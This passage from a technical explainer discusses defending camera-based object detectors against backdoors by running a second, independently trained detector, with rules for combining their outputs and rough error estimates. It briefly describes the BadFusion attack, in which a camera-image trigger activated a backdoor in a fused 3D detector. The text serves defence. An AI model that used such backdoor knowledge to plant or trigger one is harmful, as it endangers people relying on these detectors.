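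However, the second sensor has to be a separate check. Some systems feed both sensors into one network, and an attacker can put a backdoor in that network. *BadFusion* did this with a 3D object detector, and a trigger in the camera image alone activated the backdoor.

### A second detector of different descent

For most teams, running a second detector is probably the most practical check. It adds one run per frame instead of 80 and works with the same camera. It also works with a hosted service, since the customer can run another detector on the same images.

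The existing attack experiments allow a rough estimate of how well this could work. Suppose the main detector misses 98% of people with the trigger, and the trigger causes the second detector to miss 5% of them, slightly more than Chan and colleagues found for detectors without a backdoor. If the system accepts a person reported by either detector and the errors are independent, it misses about 4.9% of these people, plus those both detectors would have missed anyway.

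Accepting a box from either detector helps against disappearance but lets through every false object that either one reports. Requiring both to agree blocks most false objects but misses more people. A car might therefore accept a pedestrian detection from either detector, while an alarm system that calls the police might require agreement. With misclassification, both detectors find a sign but assign it different classes, so the system needs a rule for choosing the safer class.

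Treating every disagreement as an attack would again cause false alarms. If two clean detectors each miss 10% of people independently, they disagree about 18% of them. They would probably disagree less often than that, because both tend to miss the same small or partly hidden people. Disagreements about large, clearly visible objects are rarer and more suspicious.

Like a replacement, the second detector must not share the suspect checkpoint or backbone, or be trained on labels that the suspect detector produced. Two detectors with different designs can start from the same backbone, so choosing a different design is not enough.
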